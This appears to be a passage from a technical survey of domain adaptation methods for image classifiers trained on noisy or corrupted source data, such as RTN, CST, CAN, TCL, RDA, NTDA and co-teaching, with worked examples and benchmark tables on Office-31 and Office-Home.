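The residual transfer network (RTN), from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Residual Transfer Networks* (2016), adds two components to the feature matching in DAN. The first is a small learned correction that turns the target classifier's output into the source classifier's output. The source labels train the corrected output, so the two classifiers can differ.

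The second component is entropy minimisation, which rewards confident predictions on target images. A prediction split evenly between "mug" and "stapler" has an entropy of 1 bit, and one split 90 to 10 has 0.47 bits. Lowering the entropy moves the boundary between classes away from dense groups of target images. These groups don't depend on the source labels, so moving the boundary this way can counteract labelling errors. But if the model favours the wrong class for a whole group, entropy minimisation makes it more confident in the mistake.

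With 40% label corruption on Office-31, RTN reaches 66.7% accuracy, 11.7 points above DAN. The gap is 10 to 18 points on five tasks but only 1.4 points from Amazon to Webcam. RTN leads DAN by 4.8 points under feature corruption and by 11.8 under mixed corruption. On Office-Home with 40% mixed corruption, its lead is only 2.9 points.

Shu and colleagues credit entropy minimisation for these gains, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the learned correction. The correction might also help, by flattening confident predictions to fit labels that are right only 60% of the time. Like RTN, TCL minimises entropy on the target, so RTN is a fairer baseline for it than DANN. Under label corruption, TCL leads RTN by 9.9 points and DANN by 19.3.

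### Checking pseudo-labels against the source

Pseudo-labels are labels that the model assigns to target images and then trains on. Liu, Wang and Long (2021), in *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation*, propose a way to test them without target labels. Their method, CST, repeats two steps:

1. In the forward step, a classifier trained on the source assigns pseudo-labels to the target images.
2. In the reverse step, a second classifier learns from these pseudo-labels alone, using the same features. Training then adjusts the features so that this second classifier also predicts the source labels correctly.

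A classifier trained on wrong pseudo-labels should do badly on the source, so its source accuracy can be used to check the pseudo-labels. When the source is corrupted, some of the labels used in this check are wrong. Uniform flips weaken the check, but better pseudo-labels still score better on average. When 40% of labels are flipped uniformly across 31 classes, a perfect classifier disagrees with 40% of the source labels, and one with a true error of 20% disagrees with 51.7%. If more than half of the staplers were labelled "tape dispenser", however, pseudo-labels with the same mistake would score better than correct ones.

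CST also rewards certainty on target images, using a measure called Tsallis entropy:

S = (1 − Σ pᵢ^α) / (α − 1)

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i. As α approaches 1, S becomes the ordinary entropy that RTN uses. A larger α puts less pressure on uncertain predictions, which leaves more chance to correct a wrong pseudo-label later. At the start of each epoch, CST picks the α between 1 and 2 whose pseudo-labels work best in the reverse step. Wrong source labels can therefore also affect this choice.

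Wang and colleagues report that CST reaches 73.9% on Office-31 under 40% label corruption, only 2.0 points above MDD. Its lead is only 0.5 points under feature corruption, where it scores 86.3%, and 0.9 points under mixed corruption, where it scores 81.9%. On Office-Home, CST leads MDD by 4.9 points without corruption, but under 160% mixed corruption it scores 13.6% and MDD scores 13.7%.

CST's clean results are again a poor baseline for measuring the damage, because its accuracy from Amazon to Webcam is higher when 40% of the source images are degraded (93.7%) than when the source is intact (89.3%).

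### Grouping target images into clusters

The contrastive adaptation network (CAN) has no component for source corruption, yet it loses the least accuracy to label noise on Office-31 among the undefended methods. Kang, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Contrastive Adaptation Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, train it in a loop:

1. Average the features of the source images with each label to get one centre per class.
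2. Use these as starting centres for clusters of target images. Assign each target image to the nearest centre, move each centre to the average of its images, and repeat.
3. Give each target image the class of its cluster as a pseudo-label. On some tasks, leave out images far from their centre and classes with very few images.
4. Adjust the features so that source and target images of the same class move closer together and those of different classes move apart. Also train the classifier on the source labels.

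Averaging makes the starting centres resistant to uniform flips. If 40% of labels flip over 31 equally common classes, the images labelled "mug" are 60% mugs and 1.3% of each other class. As long as the network has not memorised the wrong labels, the expected centre is:

noisy centre = 0.587 × true class centre + 0.413 × average of all class centres

Every centre moves the same fraction of the way towards the common average, so the centres end up closer together but in the same arrangement. The clustering then adjusts the centres using only target images. Averaging does not protect a classifier trained on individual labels in this way.

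| Method | Office-31, 40% label noise | Office-Home, 40% label noise |
|---|---|---|
| DANN | 57.3 | 41.9 |
| MDD | 71.9 | 53.5 |
| RDA (defence) | 83.6 | 51.9 |
| CAN | 84.3 | 44.9 |

With corrupted source data, CAN reaches 84.3% on Office-31 in the results Zhi and colleagues list, which is 6.3 points below the clean average Kang and colleagues published. MDD loses about 17 points. From DSLR to Amazon, CAN loses only 4.3 points, although DSLR is the smallest source domain.

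CAN beats RDA only on the two tasks with Amazon as the target, by 4.3 and 8.2 points, and trails it by 2 to 3 points on the other four. Amazon is the largest domain, which fits the idea that target images supply much of the information missing from the noisy source labels.

### Why clusters may fail on Office-Home

On Office-Home, CAN averages 8.6 points below MDD and is behind on all twelve tasks. CAN's clustering works only if images of the same class have similar features. Office-Home has 65 classes, and its paintings and clip art vary more within a class than its product photographs do. Label noise also brings the starting centres closer together, so the same amount of variation puts more images in the wrong cluster. CAN then pulls these images towards the wrong source class.

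Zhi and colleagues replace each source label with the class of the nearest source centre. This cuts the share of wrong labels from 40% to 3.6% in DSLR but by only 0.1% in Clipart, so in Clipart the replacement introduces almost as many errors as it removes.

But poor source centres cannot fully explain why CAN is less accurate than MDD. If they did, the deficit should be largest with Clipart as the source, but it averages 8.0 points there, slightly less than overall. The deficit depends more on the target. It averages 13.4 points for Art and 9.3 for Clipart, but only about 6 for Product and Real-World, which contain photographs. Art is also the smallest domain, with about 37 images per class. The target images may therefore not form clusters that match the classes.

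Poor settings could also explain CAN's low accuracy on Office-Home. Kang and colleagues did not test CAN on this dataset, and Zhi and colleagues do not report its accuracy there with intact labels, so it is unclear how much of the low accuracy comes from label noise.

Class centres can work on this dataset. Zhi and colleagues' own method, CPC, also starts from the averages of the noisy source classes and reaches 63.5% accuracy. It updates the centres with target images, leaves out the 20% of images furthest from each centre, and trains the network on the target pseudo-labels. It also corrects confusions between similar classes, so the comparison doesn't show how much the centres contribute. On Office-31, the part of CPC without that correction reaches 83.6% accuracy at 40% label noise, and its accuracy at 60% noise is about the same as without noise.

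### How source errors enter pseudo-labels

When a source-only model labels the target images, the accuracy of its pseudo-labels is its target accuracy. With 40% label noise, 52.5% of ResNet-50's pseudo-labels would be wrong on Office-31 and, by Zhi and colleagues' results, 69.9% on Office-Home. Self-training from such a model starts with more wrong labels than right ones.

A network can then memorise wrong pseudo-labels just as it memorises wrong source labels. Kang and colleagues used uncorrupted source data and trained a network on fixed pseudo-labels from their first clustering. Its accuracy exactly matched that of the clustering, averaging 79.8% over four Office-31 tasks. Updating the pseudo-labels during training raised accuracy to 83.4%, and their full method, CAN, reached 86.1%.

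In CST and similar methods, the errors can also return to the source domain, because the pseudo-labels influence the shared features. Wang and colleagues call this "noise amplification". They repair labels in both domains to prevent it.

Even a perfectly labelled source produces biased pseudo-labels. Liu and colleagues show this on VisDA-2017, a 12-class dataset with computer-generated source images and real target photographs. When source and target had the same distribution, the pseudo-labels had almost the same class proportions as the true labels. When the source and target images differed, four classes rarely appeared among the pseudo-labels.

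During self-training on VisDA-2017, the error rate kept falling, but the mismatch between true and predicted class proportions stayed at about 0.26. The mismatch is half the sum of the absolute differences between each class's true and predicted shares, and at least that fraction of pseudo-labels must be wrong. Accuracy therefore could not exceed about 74% while the mismatch lasted.

Selecting confident pseudo-labels also helps less after a shift. The chance that a correct pseudo-label receives higher confidence than a wrong one falls from 89% without the shift to 78% with it.

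### When only the trained model remains

In source-free adaptation, the learner has only the trained model and unlabelled target images, because the source data is no longer available, often for privacy reasons. *Self-Supervised Noisy Label Learning for Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a label-noise problem, because the model's own predictions serve as the first labels for those images. The learner can no longer filter or repair any wrong source labels. CAN and CST also cannot run in their usual form, since both need source examples.

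Yi, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *When Source-Free Domain Adaptation Meets Learning with Noisy Labels* that pseudo-label errors differ from ordinary labelling errors. Methods for ordinary noise usually assume that every kind of image gets its true label more often than any wrong one. Domain shift can break this assumption by pushing the error rate for some images towards 100%, which Yi and colleagues call unbounded label noise.

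Their model has two classes with equally wide, bell-shaped distributions, and both shift by the same amount in the target. Suppose the centres are four standard deviations apart and both classes move one standard deviation in the direction from the first centre to the second. A source classifier that keeps the old boundary mislabels 8% of the target examples. But 98% of the examples right at that boundary now belong to the first class, so almost every pseudo-label just past it, on the second class's side, is wrong. About 4.5% of all target examples lie in the region where more than 90% of pseudo-labels are wrong.

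By the theorem, a region with an error rate of at least 1 − δ exists if the shift divided by the distance between the centres is greater than ln((1 − δ)/δ)/d, where d is the number of feature dimensions. In 2,000 dimensions, a shift of 0.23% of that distance is enough for a region with a 99% error rate to exist.

However, such a region may contain almost no examples. The region in the theorem lies within about σ√d/2 of the shifted centre of the first class, where σ is the standard deviation and d is the number of dimensions. Examples of that class are typically about σ√d from that centre, so in 2,000 dimensions practically none fall inside the region. The calculation with two classes is therefore better evidence of a practical problem than the theorem's low threshold.

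Losses designed for ordinary label noise do not solve the problem, because in such a region the best fit to the pseudo-labels is the wrong class. Yi and colleagues instead use early-learning regularisation (ELR), which relies on networks fitting correct labels before wrong ones. ELR keeps a running average ȳ of the model's predictions for each target image and adds this term to the loss:

log(1 − ȳ · f)

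The current prediction is f, and the product ȳ · f is large when ȳ and f agree. Minimising the term keeps the model's predictions close to those it made before memorising the wrong pseudo-labels. In the experiments, memorisation began within a few training steps, so a method that corrected labels only once per epoch acted too late.

| Dataset | Source model | Source model with ELR | SHOT | SHOT with ELR |
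|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 60.2 | 67.3 | 71.8 | 72.6 |
| DomainNet | 61.0 | 73.8 | 77.7 | 79.7 |
| VisDA | 46.6 | 74.6 | 82.9 | 84.1 |

SHOT is a source-free method that uses clustering to improve pseudo-labels and keeps the source model's final layer fixed. ELR, which holds a model to its early predictions, helps the plain source model much more than it helps SHOT. However, it lowers accuracy on the VisDA class "truck", from 8.0% to 4.3% for the plain model and from 58.2% to 48.2% for SHOT. Early predictions are probably of little use for a class that the model gets wrong from the start.

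In *ElimPCL*, Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) exclude suspect images before adaptation begins. They found that some confident errors were present from the start, grew stronger during training and spread to nearby images. Their method first trains only on images for which the model is confident and its prediction matches the nearest class centre. But both checks use the same source model, so corrupted source data could make both fail at once.

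### Can pseudo-label errors be bounded after all?

In *Safe-Subspace Pseudo-Label Refinement for Source-Free Graph Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept the theorem but question how widely it applies. The theorem assumes that all classes shift in the same way, and it covers the whole target, while practical methods often train on selected examples. They also object that it requires a large shift, but this claim is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 0.23% in 2,000 dimensions.

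They prove a more favourable result for target examples on which the source model's confidence is at least τ:

pseudo-label error rate ≤ 1 − τ + β

β is the most by which the model's confidence exceeds the true probability that the pseudo-label is correct. With τ = 0.9 and β = 0.2, at most 30% of the selected pseudo-labels are wrong. With β = 0.4 the limit is 50%, and the guarantee that right labels outnumber wrong ones disappears. Their method also requires nearby examples to have the same confident pseudo-label, but this check does not lower the bound.

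The two results are compatible, because a large β allows the confident errors that Yi and colleagues describe. But nobody can measure β without target labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no source-free method can guarantee correct pseudo-labels without some assumption of this kind. They tested the selection on classifying graphs, such as molecules, so their results do not show how well it works on Office-31 or Office-Home.

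### Errors from the shift and errors from the source

Domain shift produces wrong pseudo-labels even when every source label is correct, and these errors tend to affect whole groups of similar images. When source labels are flipped uniformly at random, the model memorises some of the wrong labels, which mainly adds scattered mistakes. Flips from one class to a similar class can instead produce errors that closely resemble those from domain shift.

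A corrupted source can also undermine the remedies. The early-learning theorem of Yi and colleagues assumes that at most half of the pseudo-labels are wrong. At 40% label noise, more than half of ResNet-50's pseudo-labels are wrong on both Office datasets, although the theorem covers only two classes and a linear classifier.

Confidence thresholds may fail as well. If 40% of source labels were flipped uniformly, a model that learned the label frequencies would give the true class a probability of about 60%, so a 90% threshold could reject nearly every example. A model that memorised the noisy labels might instead be confident in its mistakes.

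The studies by Yi et al., Cheng et al. and Wang, Liu et al. examine errors caused by domain shift and do not deliberately corrupt the source labels. Apparently no one has published an experiment that corrupts the source data, trains a model on it, discards the data and then adapts the model. Such an experiment could start with two models, one trained on Amazon images with intact labels and one on the same images with 40% of the labels flipped. Comparing their pseudo-labels on each webcam image would separate the errors they share, which the shift alone can explain, from those that appear only with the corrupted source. Running ELR on both models would then show which of these errors it removes.

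## Can corrupted examples be found and left out?

On Office-31, a model can find most randomly flipped labels by itself, and training without them recovers much of the lost accuracy. Results on Office-Home are less consistent, and one well-known filter does worse there than methods with no defence against corruption. Most of these filters use small-loss selection, which assumes the examples the model fits easily are clean and leaves out the rest.

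### Why wrong labels stand out

The loss of an example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives its stated label. Suppose 40% of labels flip uniformly over 31 classes, and a network has learned what each object looks like but has not yet memorised individual images. It gives a photograph of a mug a probability of about 60% for "mug" and 1.3% for each other label. The photograph has a loss of 0.51 if it is labelled "mug" and 4.32 if it is labelled "stapler", so any cut-off between these values separates the correct label from the wrong one.

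This gap closes as the network memorises the wrong labels, because their losses then fall towards zero too. It is also much narrower when the mislabelled examples of a class share the same wrong label. If all the mislabelled mugs had the label "stapler", their loss would be 0.92, not far above 0.51.

### Self-paced learning and MentorNet

The cut-off rule comes from Kumar, Packer and Koller, in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, who had a different problem in mind. Training on all examples at once can leave a model stuck in a poor solution, so they start with the easy ones. Leaving aside a term that keeps the model simple, they minimise:

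Σ vᵢ × lossᵢ − (1/K) × Σ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if the model trains on example i and 0 otherwise. Including an example adds its loss and subtracts 1/K, so it is best to include only the examples with a loss below 1/K, and all of them. In the experiments, the first round includes more than half of the examples. K then shrinks by a factor of 1.3 each round, which raises the cut-off until the model trains on every example.

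On a corrupted source, that schedule would end by admitting every wrong label. As a defence, the cut-off has to stop rising before then.

*MentorNet* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaces the fixed rule with a second network, also called MentorNet, that gives each example a weight between 0 and 1. Its inputs are the example's loss, the difference between that loss and a running percentile of recent losses, the label, and how far training has progressed. It can learn to imitate a formula, such as one that gives a weight of 1 to losses up to λ₁ and then decreases linearly to 0 at λ₁ + λ₂. It can also learn from examples that people have marked as correctly or wrongly labelled. These may come from another dataset, and a MentorNet trained on a small part of CIFAR-10 also worked on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. During the first 20% of training, MentorNet drops examples at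 random so that the main network can learn common patterns before selection begins.

Weighting by loss has the same effect as capping the loss. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, every example with a loss above 2 adds the same 1.5 to the training objective, so a wrong label can no longer dominate training as it does under ordinary cross-entropy.

Shu and colleagues tested both methods on Office-31 with 40% corruption. The table also includes their own defence, Transferable Curriculum Learning (TCL).

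| Method | Label corruption | Feature corruption | Mixed corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 47.5 | 72.5 | 59.3 |
| Self-paced learning | 64.1 | 74.9 | 72.9 |
| MentorNet | 67.2 | 75.7 | 75.0 |
| TCL | 76.6 | 79.9 | 81.5 |

Under label corruption, self-paced learning and MentorNet beat DANN by 6.8 and 9.9 points, although of the three only DANN uses the target images. MDD, which has no filter but aligns the domains better than DANN, beats both at 71.9%. MentorNet's lead of 3.1 points over self-paced learning is hard to interpret, because Shu and colleagues don't say which examples they used to train its second network.

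All three filters help most when the source is large. The next table shows how many points each one gains over ResNet-50 under 40% label corruption, averaged over the two tasks with each source.

| Source | Self-paced learning | MentorNet | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (2,817 images) | 26.8 | 27.6 | 35.5 |
| Webcam (795) | 16.2 | 19.6 | 27.8 |
| DSLR (498) | 6.9 | 12.0 | 24.0 |

The filters help least on the small sources, where ResNet-50 loses the most accuracy. With only about ten correct images per class, a network has less to learn from before it starts memorising, and each correct image that the filter discards by mistake does more harm.

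### Selecting images that resemble the target

A correctly labelled image is not necessarily useful for the target. TCL therefore adds a second criterion, similarity to the target, which it takes from the domain discriminator. It keeps source image i if:

ℓᵢ + λ × τᵢ ≤ γ, where τᵢ = −ln(1 − dᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ is the classification loss, dᵢ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the image is from the source, λ sets how much similarity matters and γ is the cut-off. An image that resembles the target images has a low dᵢ and therefore a low τᵢ.

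The example below uses made-up probabilities for four Amazon photographs of mugs, with λ = 0.5 and γ = 1.5.

| Photograph | Probability of its label | dᵢ | ℓᵢ | τᵢ | ℓᵢ + 0.5 × τᵢ | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mug, labelled "mug" | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Ordinary mug, labelled "stapler" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 0.92 | 3.45 | No |
| Mug in a typical studio shot, labelled "mug" | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 3.00 | 2.19 | No |
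| Oddly shaped mug, labelled "mug" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 1.96 | No |

The rule removes the mislabelled example, but also two correctly labelled ones. TCL rejects the studio shot because it doesn't look enough like a webcam picture, and the oddly shaped mug because the classifier doesn't recognise it yet.

TCL first trains for a few epochs on the whole source. It then alternates between choosing source images with the current network and training on the chosen ones. It leaves the rejected images out of training for both the classifier and the discriminator, but uses all target images throughout.

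The similarity criterion should matter less as training aligns the domains. Once they are well aligned, the discriminator can't distinguish them, so dᵢ is about 0.5 and τᵢ about 0.69 for every image. This adds the same constant to every score, so the selection rule becomes an ordinary cut-off on the loss.

### How much of TCL's accuracy comes from the filter?

Shu and colleagues removed parts of TCL one at a time on Office-31 with 40% mixed corruption.

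| Version of TCL | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81.5 |
| Discriminator trains on all source images | 81.0 |
| Selection by loss only | 80.7 |
| Classifier trains on all source images | 78.4 |
| Selection by similarity to the target only | 77.3 |

Filtering matters more for the classifier than for the discriminator. Shu and colleagues describe a "domino effect" in which wrong labels damage the classifier, the damaged classifier produces misleading losses, and those losses spoil the selection of examples.

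However, a single task accounts for more than half of the 3.1 points that the classifier's filter adds. Without the filter, accuracy drops from 87.4% to 77.3% on the Amazon-to-Webcam task and by an average of 1.7 points on the other five.

The filter also accounts for little of TCL's lead over DANN under this corruption, which is 15.1 points with the full method and still 12.0 when the classifier trains on the whole source. Much of the rest probably comes from entropy minimisation on the target images, which DANN lacks. RTN, which uses entropy minimisation without a filter, reaches 75.6%. The filter may matter more with 40% wrong labels than with the 20% in this test, but Shu and colleagues did not publish the same comparison for label corruption. TCL's 76.6% under label corruption is also uncertain, since Xie and colleagues obtained only 42.0%.

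### Four objections to a fixed cut-off

TCL compares each image's current loss with the same γ in every epoch. Han and colleagues raise four objections to this:

- Some classes have higher losses than others, especially when the classes differ in size. A single cut-off then removes too many images from the difficult classes.
- Training changes the network in small random steps, so an image's loss goes up and down between epochs. One bad reading can exclude a good image.
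- A good value for γ is hard to choose without labelled target data, and the losses of wrongly labelled images gradually fall below any fixed value as the network memorises them.
- The cut-off removes degraded images along with wrongly labelled ones, even though their labels are correct.

Averaging losses over several epochs makes wrong labels easier to distinguish from correct ones. Suppose a correct label has an average loss of 1 and a wrong one an average loss of 2, and both vary from epoch to epoch with a standard deviation of 1. In any one epoch, the wrong label has the lower loss 24% of the time. If the variation were independent between epochs, averaging over 30 epochs would reduce this to about once in 20,000 comparisons. The real benefit is smaller because the network changes only gradually, so the variation isn't fully independent.

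Their answer is an "offline" curriculum, the filter in their defence RDA. It selects images once, before adaptation:

1. Train a classifier on the noisy source for 30 epochs and record every image's loss in each epoch.
2. Average the 30 losses of each image.
3. Rank the images that share a label by their average loss.
4. Keep the best-ranked share p of each class and discard the rest.
5. Start again with a fresh network and adapt it to the target using only the images kept.

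With r as the estimated rate of wrong labels, the share to keep is:

p = max{1 − 1.2r, 0.8 × (1 − r)}

At a noise rate of 40%, the rule keeps p = 52% of the images, although 60% of the labels are correct. This margin reduces the number of wrong labels kept, but it also excludes at least 8 of every 60 correct ones. Above 50% noise, the second term determines p. Without that term, the rule would keep only 4% of the images at 80% noise, instead of 16%.

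This selection usually keeps images with feature noise. When Han and colleagues plotted the losses on the Amazon photographs, these images generally had lower losses than images with wrong labels. RDA can therefore discard mainly images with wrong labels and leave those with feature noise to a separate component, proxy margin discrepancy.

### What ranking within classes adds

RDA reaches 83.6% accuracy on Office-31 with 40% label corruption (its six task results average 83.9%). Han and colleagues compare it with a cut-off applied in every epoch, which reaches 73.3%, and an offline version, which reaches 75.9%. They attribute the differences to averaging the losses and taking the classes into account, so the offline version appears to use average losses without ranking by class. The table groups the results by source and uses MDD, which has no defence against corruption, as the baseline.

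| Source | MDD | Cut-off in every epoch | Average losses | Average losses, ranked by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 90.9 |
| Webcam | 72.2 | 72.0 | 72.8 | 81.6 |
| DSLR | 68.0 | 66.9 | 64.0 | 79.1 |

With Amazon as the source, averaging the losses adds nearly ten points and ranking by class adds almost nothing. With the two smaller sources, averaging adds nothing overall, but ranking by class adds 8.8 and 15.1 points. Ranking by class probably helps there because a single ranking of all the images can remove nearly every example of a difficult class that has only 16 images, while ranking within the class guarantees that about eight remain.

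The results also show that a poor filter can be worse than none. With DSLR as the source, both simpler versions score below MDD.

Under 40% mixed corruption, which has half as many wrong labels, the curriculum adds 4.6 points.

### Using distance instead of loss

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Cross-domain Image Understanding with Unsupervised Noise Removal*, look for corrupted images by where they fall in the network's feature space. Their method, Noise Tolerant Domain Adaptation (NTDA), learns one point per class, called a prototype, and assigns each image to the class of the nearest prototype. Training moves each image's features towards the prototype of its stated label.

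After 10 epochs on Amazon with 40% mixed corruption, nearly all the corrupted images were further from their prototypes than the clean ones. After 100 epochs, some corrupted images were just as close as the clean ones. NTDA therefore trains on all the images for a short warm-up before it starts to filter them.

To decide which images are too far away, it assumes that the distances come from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, one for clean and one for corrupted images. A standard algorithm estimates the centre, width and size of each. From these, NTDA calculates the probability q that an image is clean and gives it this weight:

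weight = (q − 0.5)/0.5 if q > 0.5, otherwise 0

Suppose 64% of the source images are clean, with an average distance of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the corrupted images have an average distance of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. An image at distance 2.5 has an 87% probability of being clean and gets a weight of 0.74. At distance 3 the probability is 44%, so the image gets no weight. RDA requires the noise rate in advance, but this method doesn't, because it estimates the size of both groups from the distances.

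Zhu and colleagues also measured how well the filters work on Office-31 with 40% mixed corruption. Precision is the share of selected images that are clean, and recall is the share of clean images that the filter selects. NTDA averages about 97% on both. TCL averages 88.8% precision and 92.5% recall, but its errors depend on the source:

| Source | TCL precision | TCL recall | NTDA recall |
|---|---|---|---|
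| Amazon | 96.8 | 84.0 | 93.3 |
| Webcam | 86.4 | 96.2 | 98.2 |
| DSLR | 83.4 | 97.3 | 99.8 |

On Amazon, TCL discards about 16% of the clean images and admits only 5% of the corrupted ones. On DSLR, it discards 3% of the clean images but admits about a third of the corrupted ones. The cut-off therefore appears too strict for the large source and too loose for the small one. Shu and colleagues chose γ on one task and used it for all six, which could produce this pattern. If training takes the same number of steps on every task, the network also trains on each DSLR image several times as often as each Amazon image, so it memorises the wrong labels sooner.

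Shu and colleagues report that their TCL method keeps nearly all the clean images on the task from Amazon to Webcam, but Zhu and colleagues find that it keeps 84.4%, a difference of about 280 photographs. The two groups may have used different cut-offs or measured at different points in training.

### A better filter, but a small gain

NTDA scores 83.8% under label corruption, 82.8% under feature corruption and 84.6% under mixed corruption, averaged over three runs. These scores are 7.2, 2.9 and 3.1 points higher than TCL's. Zhu and colleagues do not compare NTDA with RDA, which scores about the same under label corruption, 4.4 points higher under feature corruption and 1.8 points higher under mixed corruption.

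Better selection accounts for only part of NTDA's lead over TCL, because NTDA also has a different way of adapting to the target. Training moves the target images' features towards the prototypes, so that each image ends up near one class and its prediction becomes more certain. Zhu and colleagues tested the two components separately under mixed corruption:

| | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
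|---|---|---|
| All source images | 64.2 | 82.5 |
| Filtered source images | 74.2 | 84.6 |

Filtering adds 10.0 points when the model doesn't adapt to the target but only 2.1 when it does. Even without its filter, NTDA scores a point more than TCL does with one. Filtering and adaptation evidently correct some of the same errors, since clean target images can correct part of what the network learned from wrong labels. A filter may therefore add much less to a strong adaptation method than to ResNet-50. On the task from Amazon to DSLR, the filter even lowers NTDA's accuracy, from 88.3% to 87.1%.

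Methods with similar overall accuracy can also differ in how well they recognize each class. Zhu and colleagues tested NTDA on chest X-rays. The source images show healthy lungs and pneumonia, the target images show healthy lungs and COVID-19, and 10% of the source labels are wrong. NTDA's overall accuracy is 98.3% and TCL's is 97.2%, but the average share of each class's cases identified correctly is 89.2% for NTDA and 78.6% for TCL. They did not test NTDA without its filter on the X-rays, so we don't know how much of this difference comes from the filter.

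### When the source has extra classes

A large web collection often contains classes that the target lacks. Images from these classes can mislead the model even if their labels are correct, and a filter for wrong labels isn't designed to remove them. *Learning to Discover Knowledge* (Lan, Meng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for this case, self-paced transfer classifier learning (SP-TCL), which isn't a version of TCL despite its name.

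SP-TCL runs the self-paced schedule in reverse. It begins with every source image and lowers the loss cut-off step by step, discarding the images with the highest losses first. By the end, only pseudo-labelled target images remain. In a test without corruption, source accuracy fell during this process while target accuracy rose.

The method also replaces fixed labels with class probabilities, which it updates during training. It raises these probabilities to a power so that uncertain images count for less. With a power of 2, a highest probability of 0.8 becomes 0.64 and one of 0.4 becomes 0.16.

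| 40% label noise | TCL | SP-TCL |
|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, 65 source and 25 target classes | 54.5 | 66.9 |
| Office-31, 31 source and 10 target classes | 87.2 | 93.5 |
| Office-31, same 31 classes | 76.6 | 83.6 |

Discarding source images explains a modest part of this lead. With 40% label noise on ImageCLEF, another collection of photographs, SP-TCL scores 92.3%, or 89.3% if it keeps all the source images throughout.

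More of the lead may come from the choice of classifier. SP-TCL fits a linear classifier to fixed features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, rather than training a deep network on the noisy labels, so wrong labels cannot distort the features. LapRLS, an older method that Lan and colleagues include as a baseline, uses the same features. It penalises complicated classifiers and favours similar predictions for similar images, but does not filter out suspect examples. On Office-31 with the same 31 classes it scores 75.1%, 1.5 points below TCL, and on the Office-Home test with extra classes it beats TCL by 4.2 points. Preventing a network from memorising wrong labels can therefore work about as well as searching for them.

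### If the noise rate is wrong

RDA's rule depends on the noise rate, which Han and colleagues knew but a user would have to estimate. If the true rate is 40% and the user estimates 20%, RDA keeps 76% of the images, and at least 21% of those have wrong labels. If the user estimates 60%, RDA keeps 32% of the images and discards at least 47% of the correctly labelled ones.

Unequal class sizes cause a further problem, even when the overall noise rate is known. In a source of 498 images and 31 classes where 40% of labels flip uniformly, a class of 10 images keeps 6 of them and receives about 6.5 from other classes, so 52% of the images with its label are mislabelled. A class of 30 keeps 18 and receives about 6.2, so only 26% are mislabelled. Keeping 52% of the images under each label would leave some wrong labels in the small class and discard nearly a third of the correct ones in the large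 class. Estimating the noise rate separately for each label would solve this, but each estimate would have to come from very few images.

### Correct images that look wrong

A high loss can mean that an image is mislabeled or just difficult. Li and colleagues object that filtering out high-loss images therefore loses information about the boundary between classes, because difficult images tend to lie near it. Difficult images may be especially valuable after a domain shift. For example, a mug photographed on a cluttered desk is unusual among Amazon's product shots but closer to the webcam images.

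One way to make better use of such images is to compare them across domains. *Noise-Aware Generalization* (2025) describes a method for training on several labelled domains that contain wrong labels. The method uses the low-loss images of each class as a reference, compares each image with the references from other domains instead of its own, and relabels suspect images. Three choices each add 2% to 4% to accuracy in most settings: comparing across domains, building the references only from low-loss images, and relabelling suspect images instead of removing them.

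The loss of difficult images may also explain TCL's poor results on Office-Home with label noise. Li and colleagues report these averages:

| Method | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 47.8 | 44.6 | 36.3 |
| MDD | 51.3 | 49.1 | 36.9 |
| MentorNet | 48.4 | 41.1 | 35.2 |
| TCL | 47.0 | 38.3 | 33.0 |
| RDA | 65.8 | 53.9 | 46.1 |

TCL is less accurate than undefended MDD at every noise level, by 4.3, 10.8 and 3.9 points. MDD has a better method of aligning the domains, so the fairer comparison is with DANN, which has the same kind of discriminator as TCL but no filter. TCL is also less accurate than DANN.

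TCL's deficit depends strongly on the source domain. The values below are TCL's accuracy minus MDD's, averaged over the three tasks with each source.

| Source | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | −9.1 | −14.5 | −1.8 |
| Clipart | −9.4 | −18.3 | −8.5 |
| Product | −0.9 | −6.4 | −3.5 |
| Real-World | +2.3 | −4.1 | −2.0 |

At 20% and 40% noise, TCL does far worse when the source is paintings or clip art than when it is photographs. Paintings and clip art vary more within a class, and a network trained on ImageNet photographs recognises them less easily, so many correctly labelled images probably have high losses. A fixed cut-off would then discard too many of these images. The number of images TCL kept would test this explanation, but Li and colleagues do not report it.

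RDA keeps a fixed share of each class regardless of the losses, and it shows no such weakness at 20% noise. There it beats MDD, which has no filter, by 13.7 to 15.0 points for all four sources. At 40% noise its average lead is 4.8 points, but most of that comes from the three tasks with Art as the target, where it leads by an average of 16.0 points. On the other nine tasks, its average lead is only 1.1 points.

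## Do two models that check each other resist label noise better than one?

When two networks choose training examples for each other, target accuracy on digit images is about five points higher than when each network chooses its own. On product reviews and real web photographs, the advantage is less than half a point. Other two-model methods improve on the methods they extend, but some single-model defences score higher. The studies do not measure how often the two models make the same mistakes.

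### How one model confirms its own mistakes

Small-loss selection can reinforce its own errors. Once a network has memorised a photograph of a mug labelled "stapler" well enough for the loss to fall below the cut-off, it trains on that photograph again and the loss falls further. A correctly labelled image that the network leaves out also stays out, because the network never learns to recognise it.

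*Co-teaching* (2018) adds a second network with the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each batch of images, the procedure is:

1. Each network ranks the images by its own loss.
2. Each network picks a fixed share of the images with the lowest losses.
3. Each network trains on the images that the other one picked.

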